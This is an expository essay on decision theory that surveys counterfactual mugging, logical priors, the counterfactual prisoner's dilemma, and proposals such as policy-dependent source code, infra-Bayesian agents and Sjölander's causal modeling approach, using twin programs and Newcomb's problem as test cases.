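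Another proposal there compares the lengths of proofs. When the digit is odd, both "if it is even, he pays" and "if it is even, he refuses" are provable, because their if-clause is false. The predictor believes whichever has the shorter proof. If the digit is hard to calculate and the man's code is simple, the shorter proof will be the one that uses his code. But if the digit is easy to calculate, both statements have short proofs that don't use his code, and even a committed payer may miss the reward. One reply is that a mathematical fact can serve as a coin only if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent, which would exclude wagers on whether 2 + 2 = 4.

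Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, suggested a way to justify paying without supposing that mathematics could be different. A software agent that knows about Nesov's predictor can't be sure that its code is intact. If its calculation returns "even", either the digit is even or the predictor has altered the code to return that answer. The agent therefore doesn't know whether the digit is even, and it pays for the same reason it would have paid before the calculation.

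### Whose ignorance?

If the program can trust its calculation, the updateless answer requires it to evaluate its policy as though it didn't know the digit. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) calls this starting point a "logical prior" and suggests that a program might inherit it from creators who lacked the computing power to calculate the digit.

The verdict then depends on what the creators knew. Suppose four engineers each write a program to face the wager, and each has a different opinion about the digit:

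| Engineer's probability that the digit is odd | Value of a program that pays | Program the engineer writes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 | Pays |
| 5% | $405 | Pays |
| 0.5% | −$49.50 | Refuses |
| 0% | −$100 | Refuses |

The dividing line is a probability of 1 in 101. Later, all four programs calculate the digit, find that it is even, and receive the same request. They know the same facts and have the same goal, but two pay and two refuse. Their shared situation doesn't show which starting point is correct.

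A commenter on the 2012 post argues that logical priors are probably the right answer to the question "what kind of AI should I write?", because the programmer's ignorance provides the starting point. Dai asks which decision theory he should follow himself. That question is harder because he has no programmer and no obvious moment of ignorance to return to. He could go back to before he learned the digit, or before he learned to count.

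If he went back too far, he couldn't evaluate the wager, because he needs arithmetic to know that half of $10,000 is $5,000. But the axioms that guarantee this also determine the digit, so if he is certain of them, he can't treat odd and even as equally likely under the usual laws of probability. He has to start from a state in which he accepts the axioms and some of their consequences but not others, and he needs a way to reason from there without deriving the digit.

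Nor should an agent always ignore what it can calculate. Suppose someone offers it $100 for correctly stating whether the digit is odd or even, and charges $100 for a wrong answer. Guessing is worth nothing on average, while calculating first guarantees $100. The 2013 notes look for a method that calculates the digit for this bet but still pays in the mugging. In outline, it works like this:

1. Start with several theories, such as arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of them is inconsistent. Give each a weight.
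2. List the programs that the agent could run next. One might calculate the digit and state the result, while another might pay the predictor whatever the digit is.
3. For each program, draw random proofs from the theories, and keep the valid ones that show what payoff the program leads to.
4. Treat the share of these proofs that lead to each payoff as its probability, and run the program with the highest expected payoff.

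Choosing a program instead of an answer lets the agent respond to the digit when that is useful. The inconsistent theory proves every payoff, but if its contradiction is hard to find, the proofs of absurd payoffs are long. An agent that favours short proofs will then seldom draw one. In a theory containing "2 + 2 = 5", those proofs would be short. Someone also has to choose the theories and their weights, so the method can reproduce the engineers' different verdicts but doesn't show which one is right.

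### Asked on both sides

A man who refuses to pay the mugger can say that he gave up only money he was never going to receive. Leong and another LessWrong user, Cousin_It, independently devised a variant, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, in which that defence fails. The predictor tosses a coin and asks for $100 whichever way it lands. She then pays $10,000 if she predicted that the man would have paid on the *other* side. With a perfect predictor, his policy leads to these results:

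| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay on heads only | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay on tails only | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 |

Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 in every case, and someone who always refuses ends up with nothing, so we can see that refusing is worse without averaging over possible worlds. If the coin lands heads, $10,000 of actual money depends on what the man would have done on tails, a situation that never occurs.

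In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Leong sharpens the contrast. The predictor asks for only $1, and does $1 million of damage to the man if she predicted that he would refuse had the outcome been different. She seals her written prediction in an envelope before she explains the game, and opens it after he has decided. One commenter refuses to pay because his counterpart who saw the other outcome doesn't exist and so can't be punished. Another replies that he has just announced that he would also refuse if the outcome were different. The predictor will have foreseen that and will do the damage. A separate objection is that the new version replaces a bribe with extortion, which there may be other reasons to resist. Leong answers by stipulating that nobody will ever know what the man did and that the predictor will never do this again.

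These cases show that an agent can lose money in the actual world by ignoring what it would do in a situation that doesn't arise, but they don't show that anyone should pay in the original mugging. In the symmetric game, a man who sees heads may expect his response to match the one he would give on tails, since he decides the same way in both cases and the face of the coin is irrelevant. He can then pay for his own benefit, just as one of two identical programs cooperates because its copy will. In the original mugging, when the coin lands tails, a man who pays the $100 gets nothing back.

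A causal theorist can refuse to pay in both versions of the symmetric game. The prediction is already fixed when the predictor asks her for money, and whatever it was, refusing saves her $100 in the original version and $1 in the refined one. She would give agents who pay and end up richer the same reply she gives one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, so the variant adds little to the case against CDT for someone who already accepts that reply. It is a harder problem for anyone who thinks an agent should follow FDT in Newcomb's problem but can ignore outcomes it knows did not happen.

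The symmetric game also works with a digit of pi. The predictor tells the man truthfully whether the digit is odd or even and asks for $100. She pays $10,000 if his procedure would return "pay" when told the opposite. Payers again get $9,900 and refusers nothing. The predictor only has to run his procedure on a false input, so she doesn't need to work out what would follow if arithmetic were different. The man can therefore reasonably care what he would do if told a mathematical falsehood, even if nobody ever tells him one.

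### Dai's doubts

Wei Dai later became less confident in updateless decision theory, which he had devised. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he is unsure whether it is even on the right track, and he lists problems that it raises. Two of them directly affect the wager.

One objection to paying is that people seem to have values that depend on who and where they are. A selfish man who has seen tails cares about the man being asked for $100, not about a man who would have seen heads. Updateless theory avoids the problem by assuming that agents don't have such values. A comment on *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics* gives this conflict with selfishness as a reason to doubt that the theory handles counterfactual mugging correctly. Nesov was also unsure whether a person should pay, because he thought people's preferences might really change when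 they learn how the coin fell.

Dai's other concern is that nobody has got the obvious form of updatelessness about mathematics to work. One difficulty is that agents may race to commit. If two agents can each predict what the other will do, each may want to settle its policy before making that prediction, to make the other give way. An agent that starts from less knowledge commits earlier in this sense, but two agents that commit early may carry out their threats against each other. Dai knew of no definitive solution to any of the problems on his list.

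## Theories that avoid supposing the impossible

Several theories try to compare an agent's options without supposing that a fixed procedure returns something it does not return. The prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs is a good test of what each theory uses instead. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

### A different program in the agent's place

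Suppose the number on a hotel door is 7. "If the number on this door were even" supposes something impossible if it is about the number 7, but something possible if it is about which number is on the door. "If my decision procedure returned 'cooperate'" is ambiguous in the same way. Kocurek points out that Yudkowsky and Soares use "my decision procedure" as a name for one particular function, which could not have had a different output. If the phrase instead describes whatever procedure the agent has, the supposition is possible, because the agent could have had another procedure. Schwarz similarly suggests in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is true of some possible agents, whether or not they follow FDT.

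Kocurek thinks this reading gives the verdicts that supporters of FDT want. One of his examples is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow. Death works from a book, completed in advance, that lists the time and place of each person's death. The man can spend a peaceful evening at home or travel all night to Aleppo. Suppose the peaceful evening is worth 1 to him and escaping Death is worth 100, and let *p* be the chance that the book lists Damascus. Under CDT, the options compare as follows:

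- Staying: 1 + (1 − *p*) × 100.
- Fleeing: *p* × 100.

Fleeing is better if *p* is above 50.5 percent. But if he leans toward fleeing, he should expect the book to list Aleppo, which makes staying better. CDT therefore gives him no stable answer. On the contingent reading of FDT, he supposes that he is a man whose procedure returns "flee". The book would then list Aleppo, and he would die there exhausted. If his procedure returned "stay", he would at least have his peaceful evening, so he stays.

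The twin programs are a harder case because neither has examined the other, whereas Death's book reflects the man's character. If we imagine a different program in place of one twin, we have to decide whether the other twin is different too. Let *r* be the chance that it is. For a program that in fact defects, cooperating would yield *r* × 2 + (1 − *r*) × 0 = 2*r*, and defecting yields 1, so it should cooperate only if *r* is above one half. *r* is close to 1 if we imagine that the programmer wrote something else before copying the file, but 0 if we imagine that someone replaced one program after the copying. The contingent reading doesn't determine which of these we should imagine.

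The same choice arises in Procreation, where FDT recommends that a man have children, though this will make him miserable, because his father may have decided in the same way. Schwarz objects that FDT has the agent suppose something about what the theory recommends to everyone, not just about his own dispositions. If the son supposes only that he himself is the kind of man who has no children, his father's decision stays fixed, and the son can choose the happier life. But if we hold the father's decision fixed because he is a different person, we should presumably hold the copy's move fixed too.

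Schwarz thinks the program should defect. To get agents that cooperate, he would build ones that follow CDT and care about each other. If each program values both payoffs equally, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to it, mutual defection 2, and any other outcome 3. Cooperating is then better by 1 whatever the other program does. This avoids the impossible supposition by changing what the programs value, so it doesn't help a selfish program. Schwarz accepts that his caring agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

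Kocurek describes when the contingent reading stops helping. Let *f* be the function that the agent actually runs. His condition, Counterfactual Robustness, requires her to stay certain that she runs *f* even while she supposes that her procedure returns some other option *a*:

P(my procedure is *f* ‖ my procedure returns *a*) = 1

The same must hold while she supposes that *f* itself returns *a*. She then has no other function to imagine, and the two readings give the same results under a few modest assumptions. Most people don't meet the condition, because they don't know how they make decisions. Kocurek suggests two possible exceptions, someone who has learned her own algorithm from years of therapy or brain scans, and a theorist who is certain she would follow her favourite theory whatever it recommended. The condition may be more reasonable for artificial agents that can read their own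 code.

Knowing the code isn't enough to meet the condition. A guest who knows that the door has a 7 on it can still imagine that it had an 8. The agent must also keep her knowledge of the code while she makes the supposition. Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume this without giving a reason. If she gives up that knowledge, she has to decide what to do about her memory of reading the code.

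### Code that depends on the policy

Suppose a robot reads its source code, program A, and then turns left. It later runs A on a record of everything it had observed and finds that A outputs "left". Yet it remembers thinking that it could have turned right. To imagine reading A and then turning right, it has to imagine that A outputs "right" on that record, which is false.

According to a proposal called policy-dependent source code, the robot is wrong about what it would have read. A program can have only one policy, so a robot with a different policy has a different program. If the robot had turned right, it would have had different code, perhaps B, and would have read that code instead. This keeps the imagined world consistent, but it gives up the usual assumption that what an agent sees depends only on what it has already done. Under this proposal, what the robot reads depends on its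 whole policy, including what it does next. The imagined world's past must also be different. If the code were B, the programmers would have written B, and something would have led them to do so. Tracing these causes back eventually leads to different starting conditions, different laws of nature or a different chance event.

This helps with the twin programs if they have a common origin. If this program had cooperated, its programmers would have written a cooperator, and anyone who copied the file would have copied a cooperator. Cooperating therefore yields 2 and defecting yields 1. If two teams had written the same program independently, a change in one team's work would presumably not affect the other's, and the program would defect. FDT recommends cooperation in both cases.

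The proposal also deals with spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. A proof that program A takes the five no longer implies anything about what would happen if the agent took the ten, because an agent that took the ten would not be running A. The agent therefore does not need the chicken rule.

One critic objects that such an agent might ignore its own experience. Suppose a robot has turned left many times and got 10 each time, while turning right would yield 5. To evaluate turning right, it must imagine a world that would produce a robot that turns right despite this experience, and that world could be very unlike the actual one. If turning right yields 100 in one in ten such worlds and 5 in the others, it scores 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5. This is more than the 10 for turning left, so the robot turns right and gets 5.

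The critic also suspects the robot might never settle on turning left. Some possible robots have a built-in exception, such as turning right whenever they have done so less than a tenth of the time. If robots with that exception live in unusually rich worlds, the actual robot has a reason to act like them, so it keeps turning right about one time in ten. The critic admits this argument is loose, since the proposal doesn't yet include an exact decision procedure.

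The proposal's defender replies that every theory has to explain the robot's right turn. A logical counterfactual keeps the code of a perfect optimiser and supposes that it picks the worse option. The defender finds it less strange to imagine that the robot is not a perfect optimiser, or that it wants something else. This is a good reply about which imagined world is more natural, but the robot loses money because it treats its turn as evidence about the payoffs. The defender compares this difficulty to the smoking lesion problem and expects the proposal to have much in common with EDT.

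### No facts about the other option

A more radical view, counterfactual nonrealism, holds that there are only the actions an agent takes and the observations it receives, and no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. On this view, an agent uses only conditionals like "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", which is clearly true because somebody shot Kennedy. It does without conditionals like "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have", which is a much bolder claim. The agent can still consider what follows if it takes the ten because, for all it knows, it will take the ten.

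A program facing its copy can work out such conditionals from their code, so it cooperates. But it refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging, because once it has seen the coin land tails, it can conclude only that if it pays, it loses $100. It therefore abandons the policy it would have chosen before the toss.

These conditionals are useful only to someone who doesn't yet know what the agent does. Suppose an engineer has worked through a program's code and found that it takes the $5 bill, and she wants to say that it made a mistake. Since she knows that the program doesn't take the ten, "if it takes the ten, it gets $10" and "if it takes the ten, it gets nothing" are both true for her, so she can't use either to criticise the choice. One defender of the view came to prefer policy-dependent source code because of this difficulty. The agent also has to stay uncertain until it acts, or it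 can fall into the five-and-ten problem.

The philosopher Isaac Levi went further and argued that deliberation crowds out prediction, so that an agent cannot assign any probabilities to the options she is choosing between. One argument for his thesis concerns betting. Someone who gives an event a probability of 70 percent should normally be willing to pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it happens. But a woman who is deciding whether to go to a party can pay 90 cents for such a bet on her going, and then win it by going. The price she will pay shows how much she minds going, not how likely she thinks she is to go.

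Alan Hájek, another philosopher, replies that this shows only that bets are a poor way to measure such beliefs. A thermometer that heats the water it measures gives a false reading, but the water still has a temperature. The woman may know that she nearly always goes to parties in the end, and it would be odd if she lost that belief as soon as she started weighing her options.

If Levi is right, an agent who is still deliberating assigns no probabilities to its options. P(act) then has no value, so the formula P(outcome and act) / P(act) never becomes 0/0, but it can't give an answer either. EDT would need conditional probabilities that do not come from this ratio.

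Hájek has argued on separate grounds for probabilities conditional on events of probability zero. A random point on the Earth's surface has probability zero of being exactly on the equator, but given that it is, the chance that it is in the western hemisphere is one half. An agent that is certain to take the five could likewise have a definite expectation for taking the ten. One commenter claims that a version of EDT with such probabilities could escape both the five-and-ten problem and the troll bridge. But while the symmetry of the globe determines the probability in the equator example, an agent that is certain not to take the ten could expect either $10 or nothing from taking it without contradicting its other beliefs.

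### Forgetting what one knows about oneself

If an option is impossible only given what the agent knows about itself, the agent could ignore some of that knowledge. Chris Leong proposed that it erase facts about itself until several actions are consistent with what it still knows, and then compare those actions. A program facing its copy could forget what their code returns but remember that they have the same code. Then either both cooperate and it gets 2, or both defect and it gets 1, so it cooperates.

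The result depends on what the program erases. Suppose both programs in fact defect. If the program erases the fact that they are identical but keeps the fact that the other defects, it calculates a payoff of 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting.

Alice, who never lies and knows everything about human affairs, has the same difficulty when someone asks her whether there is poverty. If she erases only her knowledge of poverty, she again concludes that denying that poverty exists would end it. If she instead remembers the poverty and erases her honesty, she can see that denying it would be a lie and would help nobody.

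Leong later concluded that we can explain counterfactuals only by using other counterfactuals. In Alice's case, the natural reason to keep the fact about poverty is that there would still be poverty if she denied it, but this is already a counterfactual about an answer she doesn't give. Choosing the method of erasing that works best for agents also requires a counterfactual, because we would have to ask how well an agent would have done with a different method.

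Circular explanations can still be useful, as a dictionary is to people who already know some of the language. But someone who knew none of the words could not use a dictionary, and a program with no way to evaluate counterfactuals would be in the same position.

### Predicting oneself

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a framework that a mostly Google-based team published in November 2025, learn about themselves in the same way as they learn about everything else. Each hypothesis that such an agent considers is a "universe", which predicts both what the agent will observe and what it will do. In outline, it chooses like this:

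1. Give each universe a weight.
2. For each available action, update the weights as if the agent had just taken that action. Universes that predicted the action gain weight, and those that predicted something else lose it.
3. Use the updated weights to predict what will follow, and take the action with the best prospects.
4. Update the weights on the chosen action and on the observation that follows it.

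If every universe is deterministic, considering an action just means setting aside the universes in which the agent does something else. The agent never has to imagine taking a different action in the same universe. It treats its action as evidence about which universe it lives in, so it reasons as evidential decision theory recommends.

One of the framework's examples is a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two such agents that are identical but don't know it. Each cares only about the current round, and thinks the other is either an exact copy or an unrelated program. With the payoffs used here, cooperating is better once an agent is more than 50 percent sure that it faces a copy. Suppose both start at 10 percent. They defect at first, but their matching moves are evidence that they are copies. If an unrelated program would have defected in every round so far with probability *m*, the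 chance of a copy is now

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*m*),

which is above one half when *m* is below 1/9. If *m* halves after each round, both agents defect four times and cooperate from then on. But if a fifth of unrelated programs would defect forever, *m* never falls below 0.2, and the two identical agents defect forever too.

The framework gives simpler universes a higher prior probability. The description of a universe with two copies of an agent is about half as long as that of a universe with two different agents of similar complexity. This gives the agents a reason to assign a higher prior probability to facing a copy, and so to cooperate.

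These agents assign probabilities to their own actions, which seems to contradict Levi. However, the ideal version ignores its predictions about itself when it chooses. Simpler versions use predictions about what they will do later, which Levi could accept, since his thesis concerns the options the agent is considering now.

Because the updating in step 2 divides by the probability of the action, the agent must give every possible action a probability above zero. It can do so by including a universe in which it acts at random. But as it becomes surer of what it will do, its beliefs about other actions come from universes that it considers less and less likely. To define those beliefs when the probability reaches zero, the framework uses a series of beliefs that approach certainty. Suppose a program is almost certain that both programs cooperate, and gives a tiny probability ε to one other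 outcome:

- If that outcome is that both defect, the program expects 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.
- If that outcome is that only this program defects, it expects 3 from defecting, so cooperating is not its best choice.

In both cases, as ε shrinks to zero, the program approaches certainty that both cooperate. It could not learn which of these beliefs about defecting to adopt by watching both programs cooperate. The framework also defines an equilibrium in which all players evaluate untaken actions in the same way, but someone has to supply the distribution over universes they use, just as someone has to supply FDT's graph.

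These agents also make EDT's mistakes, such as paying the blackmailer who writes about termites. The framework leaves out FDT because FDT is hard to formalise for agents that make a series of decisions.

### Planning for the worst

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed since 2020, lets an agent consider several hypotheses without giving them probabilities. The agent scores each policy by its expected payoff under whichever hypothesis is worst for that policy, then chooses the policy with the highest score. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first proof-of-concept agent of this kind, for simple problems with finitely many outcomes.

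Each of the agent's basic hypotheses combines a probability distribution with a scale λ and a constant *b*. The hypothesis assigns a policy the value λ × E + *b*, where E is the policy's expected payoff under the distribution. When an observation rules out some outcomes, the agent adds their value to *b* instead of discarding it. This is meant to keep its later choices consistent with its original plan, which is also what an updateless agent wants in the counterfactual mugging. Aryal and colleagues do not test that case.

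They do test Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chooses a probability *p* of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability *p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's expected payoff is therefore

10 × [*p*(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − *p*).

This increases with *p* if α is above 0.55 and decreases if α is below 0.55. At 90 percent accuracy, for example, always taking one box yields $9 on average and always taking both yields $2. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy at each level of accuracy.

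The agent never supposes anything impossible, because its model treats its policy as an input, as in Demski and Garrabrant's comparison with a video game. But the experimenters gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way her prediction depends on the policy, so it had nothing to learn and no unknown danger to plan for. Aryal and colleagues claim that the agent takes one box for the correct reason, whereas EDT misrepresents the causal structure. But it takes one box because its model lets the prediction vary with its policy, and causal theorists and supporters of FDT disagree about whether to allow this.

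Planning for the worst would make a difference to the twin programs, which the experiments don't include. Let *p* be the probability that this program cooperates. If its copy uses the same *p* but makes its own random draw, the expected payoff is

2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + *p*,

so the program should always cooperate. Now suppose it also considers the hypothesis that the other program always defects. Its expected payoff under that hypothesis is 1 − *p*, which is lower than 1 + *p* whenever it might cooperate. The best it can guarantee is 1, by always defecting. It would defect even if it had very little reason to take the extra hypothesis seriously.

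Another experiment shows the benefit and drawback of this caution. The agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, without knowing which is which. In "risky" worlds, the agent also sometimes loses 1,000 when it plays the better machine. When 99 percent of worlds were risky but an ordinary Bayesian agent believed only 1 percent were, its catastrophe rate was 65 percent, compared with 4 percent for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct probability did just as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1 percent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent typically fell 39.6 short of the best possible policy, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct probability.

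### Imposing a theory on a population

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers a policy-maker who can influence how people make decisions, for example through education, and wants to know which decision theory to promote. He scores each theory by the average utility a population would get if everyone in it followed that theory. People could have followed a different theory, so this comparison requires only an ordinary causal intervention.

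In Newcomb's problem, imposing CDT makes everyone take both boxes. If the predictor is accurate enough, imposing EDT makes everyone take one. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing if the policy-maker imposes CDT instead of EDT. CDT then gives the higher average if

Δ < $1,000 / $1,000,000 = 0.1 percent.

Knowing that the predictor has been right 99 percent of the time is therefore not enough to tell which theory does better. She may have relied on people's age, sex and education. Teaching everyone a new decision theory wouldn't change these, so her predictions would stay the same, Δ would be zero, and CDT would do better by $1,000 per person. Or she might have observed eye movements or brain activity that depend on which theory people follow. If she stayed 99 percent accurate whichever theory they followed, Δ would be 98 percentage points, and EDT would do far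 better.

Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, in which each agent maximises her own expected utility instead of the population's average. Suppose 60 percent of people are better off smoking and the rest are better off not. Under CDT as he defines it, everyone smokes, while under his theory each person does what is best for her. He proves that his theory is the best one to impose if people's beliefs are correct and a theory affects them only through their actions. A predictor who can detect which theory people follow violates the second condition. In Newcomb's problem, followers of his theory take both boxes, and he assumes that the predictor treats them like followers of CDT, so the two groups do equally well.

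His framework assumes that agents act independently, so it does not cover the twin programs. If we extend it to them, imposing EDT on both gives each program a payoff of 2, and imposing CDT gives each a payoff of 1. A causal theorist can accept this result, because the policy-maker causes both programs to change, just like someone who rewrites the code before copying it. The causal theorist can therefore advise the policy-maker to promote cooperation and still advise a program to defect when it is about to move.

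Followers of the theories that Sjölander compares still have to evaluate options they don't take. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of EDT needs to know the average payoff of people who take both boxes. Sjölander admits that this seems slightly circular, because the follower uses a statistic about people's choices to make one of those choices. He answers that her beliefs exist before she acts and cause her action. This explains how she can have the beliefs, but not what would make them correct once the policy-maker has succeeded. If everyone follows EDT and takes one box, there are no two-boxers to average over, and the formula for their expected payoff gives 0/0.
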